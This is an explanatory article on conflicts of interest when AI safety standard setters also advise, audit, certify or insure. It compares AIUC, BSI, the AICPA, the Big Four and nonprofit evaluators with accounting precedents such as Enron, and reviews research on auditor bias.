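# Conflicts of interest when AI safety standard setters also sell audits and advice

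## Standards, audits and advice, and how their interests conflict

An AI safety standard is a set of written criteria for judging an AI company, system or product. Some organisations write these standards, while others help companies meet them, check whether companies do, or certify those that pass. Audits, tests and certifications are known as assurance, because they give outsiders grounds for confidence in something they cannot inspect. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance goods and services in the UK, around 80 of them specialists.

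One organisation can hold several of these roles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), for instance, publishes a standard for AI agents and sells insurance linked to it. An organisation that writes the criteria, sells advice on meeting them and judges the result has a financial reason to please its clients. Whether that makes its judgements less reliable is an old question in company accounting, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from there.

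### From the standard to the certificate

In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained certification under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard (Anthropic, 2025). Several organisations had a part in that certification.

As standard setters, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission write the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, which they publish jointly. ISO explains that the standard is about building an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews that govern a company's work on AI. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company could hold the certificate and still release an unsafe model.

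Next, the company has to prepare, either with its own staff or by buying advisory services, meaning paid help with designing, improving or preparing whatever an auditor will judge. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certifiers, calls this "management system consultancy". European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality* (2021) gives the definition, which covers taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining the system, for example by writing its manuals or giving specific advice on how to build it. A firm hired to draft a company's risk assessment procedure is a consultant in this sense.

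An audit examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, borrows its account of assurance from accountancy. It lists five requirements for an assurance engagement: three parties, a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, enough evidence of the right kind, and a conclusion. In the audit of Anthropic, the three parties are Anthropic (the auditee), the auditing firm Schellman Compliance, and the customers and members of the public who want to rely on the result. The subject is Anthropic's management system, and the criteria come from ISO/IEC 42001.

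*What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a guide from Sensiba, a firm in the certification business, describes the first stage of a certification audit as mostly document review. Auditors read the company's policies and procedures, ask whether it understands the requirements, and list the gaps. In the second stage, they look for evidence that the company follows its policies and procedures in practice.

Schellman also acted as certifier. Certification is a formal statement, usually a certificate, that a company or system meets a standard. Accreditation is another body's recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, had accredited Schellman. ISO (2025) did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certifiers, until six months after Anthropic's certificate. Accreditation is not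 compulsory, as ISO points out, so customers may also see certificates from firms that no accreditor has examined.

ISO itself only sets standards. It issues no certificates and, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*, does not accredit certifiers. Its national members can do more. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells certification, and in March it announced that it was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditors (BSI, 2026).

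Writers on AI assurance do not all use the same terms. Groves and colleagues call an auditor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it examines and "third-party" if it has none, though they acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice. Taken strictly, their definition means that any auditor a company hires to examine itself is second-party, including the certifiers that ISO describes as independent bodies.

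### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest creates a risk of biased judgement, but it is not proof of bias. The standard definition comes from a US Institute of Medicine committee, in a report published by the National Academies. A professional has a primary interest to serve, such as the welfare of patients, and a secondary one, such as income, that may unduly influence judgement about the primary one. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* makes explicit that a conflict can exist without anyone misbehaving.

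A laboratory that tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities and hopes the developer will renew its contract has a conflict of interest from the day it signs, even if it reports every fault it finds. The conflict therefore does not show that a particular audit is wrong. How often such conflicts lead to bad judgements has to be established by counting cases.

Auditors' ethics codes address the risk by requiring independence. An auditor is independent in fact if its interests do not affect its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would believe that they do not. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2024), requires both and calls independence in fact "independence of mind".

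An auditor's actual impartiality can differ from how impartial the auditor appears. An auditor who owns shares in an AI developer may judge it fairly, and outsiders would still be right to object. Another may have no visible tie to the developer but go easy on it out of admiration for its founders. Since nobody can observe a state of mind, regulators mostly police what they can see, such as shareholdings, contracts, fees and former jobs. IESBA warns that bias can be unconscious, so an auditor's sincere assurance of fairness is weak evidence. It is therefore a little odd that IESBA has accountants judge for themselves how they appear to outsiders, by imagining what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude.

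### Five threats

IESBA sorts the circumstances that can compromise an auditor into five categories. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Threat | What might go wrong | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement | A testing firm earns a third of its income from one developer and fears losing the contract if it fails the developer's model |
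| Self-review | The auditor cannot properly evaluate its own firm's earlier work | A firm designs a developer's safety tests in spring and audits them in autumn |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes a client's position so far that it loses objectivity | An auditor tells legislators that a client's model is safe, then has to assess the model |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too accepting | After eight years with the same safety team, an auditor stops checking its explanations |
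| Intimidation | Pressure, real or perceived, deters the auditor from acting objectively | A developer hints that it will withdraw access to its models if a critical finding appears |

A single arrangement can create several of these threats at once. Selling advice to an audit client creates a self-interest threat because it brings the auditor extra income, and a self-review threat whenever the advice shapes something the auditor later examines. IESBA gives accountants three ways to deal with a threat that is too serious to accept: remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or decline the work.

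Clause 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certifiers of management systems from offering management system consultancy at all. If a related body has advised the client, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, decided in *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017) that an individual with a consultancy company, such as a freelance auditor who consults on the side, counts as a "body", so the two-year wait or something similar applies.

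The rules on fees are much less strict. A certifier that must turn down consulting work may still take fees from the companies it certifies. Accredia (2020), the Italian accreditor, notes in its guidance on the same standard that the clients who pay for certification are a certifier's source of income and a potential threat to its impartiality. CDEI saw a related problem in how AI companies buy assurance, since they can commission only the kinds that make them look good.

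### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, comes up in nearly every discussion of auditors who also sell advice. It was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Researchers class the consulting income as non-audit fees, meaning anything an auditor earns from a company it audits for work other than the audit. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the whole package "an integrated audit".

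Enron's accounts concealed how much of its business and risk lay outside them. The company had moved assets and liabilities into affiliated entities that it left off its books. A presentation to its finance committee in October 2000 showed that such affiliates held about $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the investment partnerships on the other side of these deals and profited from them. Enron presented a set of structures called the Raptors as hedges against losses on its investments, but the hedges were backed largely by Enron's own stock. Investors got a footnote of about one page, which the subcommittee found nearly unintelligible.

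Andersen had helped build these arrangements. It billed $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and another affiliate, and about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. In October 2001 Enron disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, because the method used to account for the Raptors had broken accounting rules. Andersen had recommended that method, so its audit was a clear case of self-review.

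In February 2001, according to a document described by Fox News (2015), Andersen considered its future with Enron, estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept the client. The following month, it removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his Enron oversight role at Enron's request. A senator later asked the chairman of Enron's audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. The chairman said no: "They would not last very long if they did that."

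Andersen soon collapsed too. Enron's board dismissed the firm in January 2002 (Accountancy Age, *Enron board gives Andersen the sack*, 2002). In March federal prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and in June a jury convicted it. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained. Neither the trial court nor the Supreme Court had to decide whether consulting fees had corrupted the audit.

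In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the advice that auditors may sell to audit clients. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had recommended a prohibition that same month, and faulted Enron's directors for letting Andersen both audit and advise the company. The Congressional Research Service (2002), also writing in July, was more cautious and listed as an open question whether extensive consulting had compromised Andersen's independence.

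Enron shows that the threats in the ethics codes are real possibilities and, in some detail, how they operate. It cannot show that the consulting fees caused the failure. Without the consulting, Andersen would still have had an audit worth $25 million a year and a strong reason to keep it. This is economic dependence, where an auditor could lose so much income from one client that reporting bad news is costly. Enron is also famous because it collapsed. The large accounting firms of the time sold advice to many audit clients that never did, and a single collapse cannot show whether those audits were worse than audits by firms that sold no advice.

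The Enron case complicates the argument against auditors giving advice. Audit quality is the chance that an auditor both finds a material problem and reports it. Andersen's staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting and voiced them inside the firm, but Enron's directors told the subcommittee that those concerns never reached the board. The audit committee's chairman saw a significant benefit in Andersen's day-to-day involvement and its help in designing complex transactions from the start. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea". Both men could have had a point, if the consulting helped Andersen see the problems but the income from it discouraged the firm from reporting them.

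These readings lead to three positions on AI assurance. Some people would separate the roles, so that whoever writes a standard or judges compliance with it cannot sell advice to the companies being judged. Others would combine the roles, arguing that organisations that write standards, advise and audit learn things in each role that improve their work in the others. A third group considers advice secondary and thinks the most important reform is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

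## Who combines these roles in the AI market

In late 2026, no organisation holds every role in AI assurance, but AIUC and BSI each lack only one. AIUC writes a standard for AI agents, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass, but other firms do the audits. BSI tests, audits, certifies, advises and publishes standards, but sells no insurance. Most other organisations in this market hold two or three roles, and several of them work with AIUC.

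Much of the public information about these businesses comes from their own marketing, which is a good guide to what they sell and who does which job, but not to how strictly they judge.

### AIUC and its standard

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025, with $15 million from investors, to make companies more confident about using AI agents. These systems carry out tasks with little human supervision, such as answering customers' calls or writing and running code. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company planned to offer standards, audits and liability cover together. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor.

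The standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 controls, which are safeguards or procedures that a company should have in place. They fall under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They address threats such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work as a whole.

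AIUC updates the standard every quarter and develops it with a consortium of security executives from large companies. The consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026 and more than 250 by August. Some companies both help develop the standard and are certified under it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, supplied technical advice for the standard and was the first company to earn the certificate, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing.

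A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate first decides which agent to submit. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company has a lot of say over what the certificate will cover. The company also chooses its auditor from the firms that AIUC has accredited.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) sets out the rest of the process, which takes most companies four to eight weeks:

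1. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard and list the gaps.
2. AIUC's staff work with the company to close the gaps, for example by updating policies or adding technical safeguards.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial tests, which try to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful content.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and determines whether the agent meets the standard.

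AIUC then issues the certificate. Helping a company close its gaps is advisory work in the accounting sense, although AIUC provides it as a stage of certification.

The auditor's part in the preparation is less clear. Schellman says that it only assesses and does not consult or advise, but its announcement of the partnership (Schellman, 2026) lists "certification guidance" among its tasks, alongside collecting evidence and writing reports. Sensiba has a larger part, according to its *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. It looks for gaps at the start of the engagement, promises clients "practical recommendations", and expects them to fix problems before the technical tests. It then sends its audit report to AIUC.

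Finding gaps is an ordinary part of auditing, including in the first stage of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but telling a client how to fill them is closer to consultancy. Separate consultancies also sell help with preparing for audits. One that advertises through AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers to find a company's gaps before the formal audit and plan the order in which the company seeks AIUC-1 and other certificates.

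ElevenLabs reports that its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, while other products have been through far fewer. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a company that fails a quarterly test.

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and also accredits its auditors, whereas outside bodies such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredit auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others. Sensiba had provisional accreditation while it completed a "witness audit", in which an accreditor watches an auditor at work, and announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

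### The insurance that follows the certificate

ElevenLabs was the first company to take out an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers losses caused by its voice agents, such as when one gives a customer incorrect information. The test results help insurers estimate how often an agent will fail. Kvist told Goldman that agents that pass the audit could get better terms.

Outside insurers back AIUC's policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC therefore does not carry all of this risk itself. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as a managing general agent rather than a licensed insurer. A managing general agent designs policies, sets prices and commits an insurer to the cover. By this account, the insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns a commission, which may be larger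 if claims are low. AIUC's founders argue that this gives the company a reason to certify carefully.

By August 2026, the link between certification and insurance had become a selling point. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, whose product writes software, obtained AIUC-1 certification and that this certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

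Other businesses insure AI without combining these roles. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes a Canadian company, also a managing general agent, that deals solely in AI liability insurance. AIUC sells insurance alongside its own standard and certificate.

### The accountants

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is the professional body for certified public accountants in the United States. It writes the criteria for SOC 2, a widely used examination of how well a company controls its information systems. Licensed accountants who are independent of the company carry out the examinations (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the criteria.

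AIUC presented its standard from the start as a SOC 2 for agents. On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune, the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes AIUC's quarterly retests. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells both services.

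The two halves, a SOC 2 examination and the AIUC-1 tests, cover different risks. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. In the SOC 2 examination, an accountant might check whether the company restricts its employees' access to customers' records. In the AIUC-1 tests, AIUC might pose as a customer and try to talk the agent into revealing those records or paying a refund that isn't owed. The accountant issues a report on the examination, and AIUC issues a certificate based on its tests.

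The offering brings together two standard setters. The AICPA writes criteria and leaves the examinations to accounting firms, while AIUC tests and certifies against its own standard.

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) already had large advisory businesses and have been adding AI assurance to them. PwC UK (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in July 2025, offering formal independent assurance over a client's AI controls. It described the service as distinct from its existing advisory work, which includes helping clients manage AI risks and test AI tools. Deloitte and EY have confirmed that they are also developing AI assurance services, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*.

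KPMG has both sold and bought AI assurance. Its assurance services include monitoring how clients' AI agents behave (Bramwell, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). In August 2026, it became the first of the Big Four to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent platform that KPMG built, and followed more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). The certificate therefore provides assurance only about that product, not about the quality of KPMG's audits.

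KPMG announced at the same time that it would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, which helps shape the standard. Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, said the certificate made possible "a broader assurance relationship" between the two firms. KPMG is therefore AIUC's auditee, a contributor to its standard and a seller of AI assurance itself.

### BSI and the Cloud Security Alliance

BSI was in the standards business long before it offered AI services. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advertises standards, ISO/IEC 42001 certification, consulting, compliance software, and courses on implementing, managing and auditing an AI management system. BSI also tests AI systems for performance, bias and robustness, and assesses high-risk biometric systems under the European Union's AI Act.

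BSI says on its website that it cannot provide both consultancy and certification to the same client where there may be a conflict of interest. The rule covers consultancy on both products and management systems. It applies only to services for the same client, so BSI could advise one AI developer and certify its competitor.

This kind of ban is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which prohibits management system consultancy for any client. BSI does not explain in its notice how the group divides the two businesses between its companies, or how it decides whether a conflict may exist.

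BSI, a national standards body, also audits companies against a standard from AIUC, a startup. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers what it calls the operational controls audit, which assesses a company's AI governance, policies and processes.

The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing and AI. It writes two catalogues of controls, the Cloud Controls Matrix and the AI Controls Matrix, and trains and certifies security professionals. It also runs the STAR Registry, a public list where companies publish their security and privacy controls so customers can compare them.

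The Cloud Security Alliance is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1, along with Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud, Cisco and others. On 30 June 2026, it began to let companies on the registry that hold an AIUC-1 certificate add the trustmark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It already did the same for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AIUC and its auditors, not the Alliance, test the agents, but the Alliance helps to write the criteria and publicise the results.

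### Nonprofit evaluators

Some organisations that examine the most capable AI models sell neither certificates nor insurance. METR is a research nonprofit that, as Goldman notes, evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies deployed them. Such an evaluation investigates what a model can do and how dangerous that might be, and produces findings instead of a certificate. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer before he helped found AIUC, so people as well as methods have moved between the two kinds of organisation.

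The organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum combine standard setting with testing. They evaluate AI models and wrote AEF-1, a set of conditions for independent evaluation. AEF-1 contains criteria for the evaluation itself, whereas AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, contains criteria for a company's product.

Nonprofit evaluators and commercial auditors may increasingly be considered for the same work. Desai reports that an accord the White House released on 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their safeguards work. Either kind of organisation could do these assessments.

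### The roles compared

The table covers the main AI services that each organisation advertises or is known for. An organisation may still do work marked with a dash.

| Organisation | Writes standards | Tests | Audits | Certifies | Advises | Insures | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | AIUC-1 | Yes | Accredits the auditors | Yes | Helps to close gaps | Yes, with partner insurers | Companies seeking certificates or cover |
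| BSI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to its same-client rule | – | Buyers of its standards and services |
| AICPA | SOC 2 criteria | – | Leaves this to accounting firms | Joint offering with AIUC | – | – | For SOC 2, the company examined pays its accountant |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Control matrices; contributes to AIUC-1 | – | – | Lists certificates from others | Training | – | Corporate members, among others |
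| Schellman | – | Yes | Yes | ISO/IEC 42001 | Says it does not | – | The auditee |
| Sensiba | – | Yes | Yes | ISO/IEC 42001 | Recommendations during audits | – | The auditee |
| KPMG | Belongs to the AIUC-1 Consortium | Monitors agents | Yes | – | Yes | – | Clients |
| PwC | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Clients |
| Deloitte | – | – | Developing AI assurance | – | Yes | – | Clients |
| EY | – | – | Developing AI assurance | – | Yes | – | Clients |
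| METR | No certification standard of its own | Yes | – | – | – | – | Mainly donors |
| AI Evaluator Forum | AEF-1 | Through its members | – | – | – | – | Varies by member |

The most common combination is assurance and advice, which is the core of the Big Four's business in AI and elsewhere. The AI Evaluator Forum's members instead both write criteria and carry out tests. Schellman and METR examine AI systems without selling advice, but Schellman is paid by the companies it audits.

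## The case for separating the roles

Advocates of separation object most to combining assurance with advice, the most common pairing in the AI market. They argue that even an honest auditor who also advises a client has more to lose by reporting problems and is less likely to notice them.

### What a bad report costs the auditor

The economic part of the argument goes back to two 1981 papers by the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* and *Auditor size and audit quality*. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both finds a problem and reports it, so an auditor can fail by missing a problem or by finding it and not reporting it.

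*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's reasoning about silence. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor's staff have to learn how the business works. A rival would have to pay for that learning again, so the existing auditor can charge more than its costs and still keep the client. Accounting firms expect these profits and compete for new clients by bidding below cost in the first year, which accountants call low-balling. If the client dismisses the auditor after that year, the auditor loses the later profits that were meant to make up for the discount.

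Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. But any profit that depends on keeping the client gives the client the same hold over its auditor, and advice can bring in much more profit than the audit.

A simple inequality expresses the incentive. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem that the client wants left out of the report. If only money matters, silence pays when

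**q(A + N) > dL**

A is the auditor's future profit from auditing the client, and N is its future profit from advising the client. The chance that an unfavorable report loses the client is q. The chance that a concealed problem later comes to light is d, and L is what the auditor would then lose through lawsuits, penalties and the departure of other clients. The left side is the expected cost of reporting the problem, and the right side is the expected cost of staying silent. The formula illustrates DeAngelo's idea but is not her own.

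Suppose an auditor has a 50% chance of losing the client if it reports (q = 0.5), $2 million of future audit profit (A), a 10% chance of exposure if it stays silent (d = 0.1) and a $20 million loss if exposed (L).

| Future profit from advice (N) | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.5 × $2m = $1m | 0.1 × $20m = $2m | Reporting |
| $2m | 0.5 × $4m = $2m | $2m | Neither |
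| $6m | 0.5 × $8m = $4m | $2m | Silence |

The severity of the problem and the chance of exposure are the same in every row. With $6 million of advice at stake, reporting the problem would pay again only if the chance of exposure rose above 20% or the loss from exposure rose above $40 million.

Three dollars of advice for every dollar of auditing is plausible. Around the time of Enron's collapse, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) studied filings from more than half of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies. These companies paid their auditors an average of $2.69 for other services for every dollar of audit fees, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*. The inequality uses profits rather than fees, but consulting was often more profitable than auditing.

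A ban on selling advice to audit clients sets N to zero. Operational separation does less, because the firm's owners still receive the advisory profit, though it may no longer affect the pay of the partner who signs the audit.

### Cheap audits that sell advice

In DeAngelo's account, a firm sells a cheap first audit to win later audits. Selling advice gives the firm another reason to do so. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Max Bazerman and two colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how competition had pushed down audit prices. Firms had once billed junior auditors' time at about four times its cost. By the 1990s they commonly billed less than twice the cost, and they could bill below cost when trying to take a client from a competitor.

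A firm can afford such prices if the audit leads to consulting work. In the example above, suppose the auditor makes no profit on the audit, so that A is zero, but still expects $6 million from advice. The expected cost of reporting is then $3 million, and the auditor still does better financially by staying silent. The audit has become a way to find consulting customers, and a critical report could lose them.

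The bankruptcy of Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain, shows how pressure to sell services can fall on an individual auditor. Phar-Mor's auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, failed to detect manipulations that overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. Investors who sued the firm contended that the partner in charge of the audit was "hungry for business" because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing in 1988 for selling too few of its services. The following year, he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. A federal jury found the firm liable to the investors, though the verdict doesn't establish that sales pressure caused the auditors to miss the fraud. A ban covering only sales to the audited company might not have helped, since some of the buyers were people close to the company.

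Regulators still worry that firms will use audits to sell other services. In November 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council warned audit firms against overhyping their use of AI to sell clients additional services, as Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*. In AI assurance, Schellman advertises that it does no "upselling" as a reason to trust its assessments. The Big Four accounting firms also sell advice, and a cheap AI audit could help them find buyers for it.

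### Bias that auditors don't notice

The inequality describes an auditor who knows about a problem and decides what to do. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that the greater danger is unconscious bias, which leads honest auditors to interpret evidence in ways that suit themselves and their clients.

Accounting gives auditors plenty of room for judgment. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites a survey in which 67% of audit partners said they negotiated with at least half of their clients over how to account for particular items, according to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida. Auditors spend much of their time approving other people's figures, which makes it easy to go along with a doubtful one. A harsh report immediately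 hurts people the auditor knows, whereas a lenient one may hurt strangers years later. Small indulgences can grow into deliberate concealment. The paper calls this gradual process "moral seduction", because most professionals do not notice the pressures building up.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants played the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same file and privately predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much larger sums than defendants, even though the predictions could not affect the award. Neither paying people for accuracy nor having them write an essay for the other side measurably reduced the gap. After the researchers explained the bias, participants expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. The MIT Sloan Management Review article reports that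 the bias shrank substantially when people read the file before learning which side they were on.

This last finding helps explain why self-review is a problem even when no fee is at stake. An auditor who has already advised a company has its own advice to defend when it reads the evidence. It may also miss the same risks that it missed as an adviser. For example, an adviser might assume that attackers will reach an AI agent only through its chat window, and design safeguards for that. If the same adviser later tests the agent, it will probably attack the chat window and overlook instructions hidden in an incoming email. The certification process at AIUC carries this risk because AIUC's staff help a company close gaps and then test the result.

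*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a more direct test, in which 139 professional auditors judged five hypothetical cases where accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. That difference was statistically significant, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they themselves would have valued the disputed items. All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", so they had good reason to be careful.

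In a second experiment, members of the public advised the buyer or the seller of a company. Each adviser then privately estimated the company's value for the researchers and could earn a bonus for coming close to the $14 million set by a panel of professors. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. A third experiment paid every adviser a flat $9, and the two sides still disagreed. Of these advisers, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

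These results support keeping advisers and judges apart, but they fit less well with the claim that larger fees produce more bias. The second experiment varied how advisers were paid, with some clients able to reward them with future business, but the pay scheme made no significant difference to their private estimates. The experiment divided only 56 advisers among three pay schemes and two sides, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The auditors in the first experiment had no advice to sell and favoured the company merely because they imagined it had hired them, so a ban on selling advice would not remove that bias.

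Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted ownership separation, with accounting firms completely divesting their consulting and tax businesses. They also proposed fixed audit contracts that clients could not end early or renew. They doubted that heavier penalties would help much, since people cannot easily be deterred from a bias they don't know they have. They also had little faith in disclosure, which they thought might make auditors more biased.

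### Why reputation may not be enough

DeAngelo's model also gives a reason to trust large auditors. A firm that conceals one client's problem risks the profits from all its other clients if the truth comes out. Simunic and Stein describe these profits as a "collateral bond" against cheating. If the auditor in the earlier example has 300 other clients worth $2 million each, and a scandal would drive away a tenth of them, it stands to lose $60 million. The expected cost of silence rises to $6 million, so reporting the problem makes financial sense even with $6 million of advice at stake.

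*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found evidence that this restraint works. It studied 6,747 American companies and the local offices of the five largest accounting firms that audited them. Measured by clients' sales, every client made up less than 0.2% of its accounting firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or short of cash, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the year if it was one of their office's larger clients. If dependence made auditors lenient, they should have been less likely to give those clients a warning. Francis sent the results to the SEC, which was then considering restrictions on consulting, and told it that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient.

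The study seriously challenges the claim about economic dependence, but it does not settle the question of advice, and Francis acknowledged that it was not about non-audit services. An auditor with a larger audit client has more to lose if it is dismissed and more to lose in a scandal. Selling more advice to the same client clearly increases what the auditor would lose if dismissed, but may add little to what it would lose in a scandal. Studies of non-audit fees test the effect of selling advice more directly.

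Reputation restrains an auditor only if concealed problems tend to surface. If they rarely do, even an enormous potential loss makes little difference. The partner who decides may care more about this year's bonus than about the firm's reputation, and some clients may prefer an auditor known for leniency. An auditor who is unaware of being biased won't weigh the risk at all. Arthur Andersen had as much to lose as almost any firm in the world, but it failed at Waste Management before it failed at Enron. Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had helped to hide the accurate figures.

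### Calls for separation in AI

In AI assurance, much of the criticism has focused on AIUC. Security researcher Zack Korman argues that its combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies taking payment from the companies they rate, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, told Mindgard that buyers should understand before they commit that "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity."

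AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". His claim implies that AIUC has a larger L in the inequality than an ordinary certifier, because it suffers when a certified agent causes losses. This is reasonable, but if AIUC earns commission while a partner insurer pays the claims, as Mindgard reports, its share of those losses is limited. Companies can also obtain the certificate without buying a policy, which leaves only AIUC's reputation at stake. Each certificate also creates a potential insurance customer for AIUC.

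Some support for separation comes from the assurance business itself. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls it reviews. She criticises the White House accord of September 2026 for failing to define independence or explain how to handle conflicts. Schellman says it sells only assessments, so rules against combining assessment with advice would suit it. Desai also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, even though AIUC helps clients close gaps before testing them.

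Nonprofit evaluators face criticism too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and have former industry staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, overlooks past consulting, recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop a developer from using access to future models as leverage. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still have a conflict of interest if it depends on that developer for the chance to do the next evaluation.

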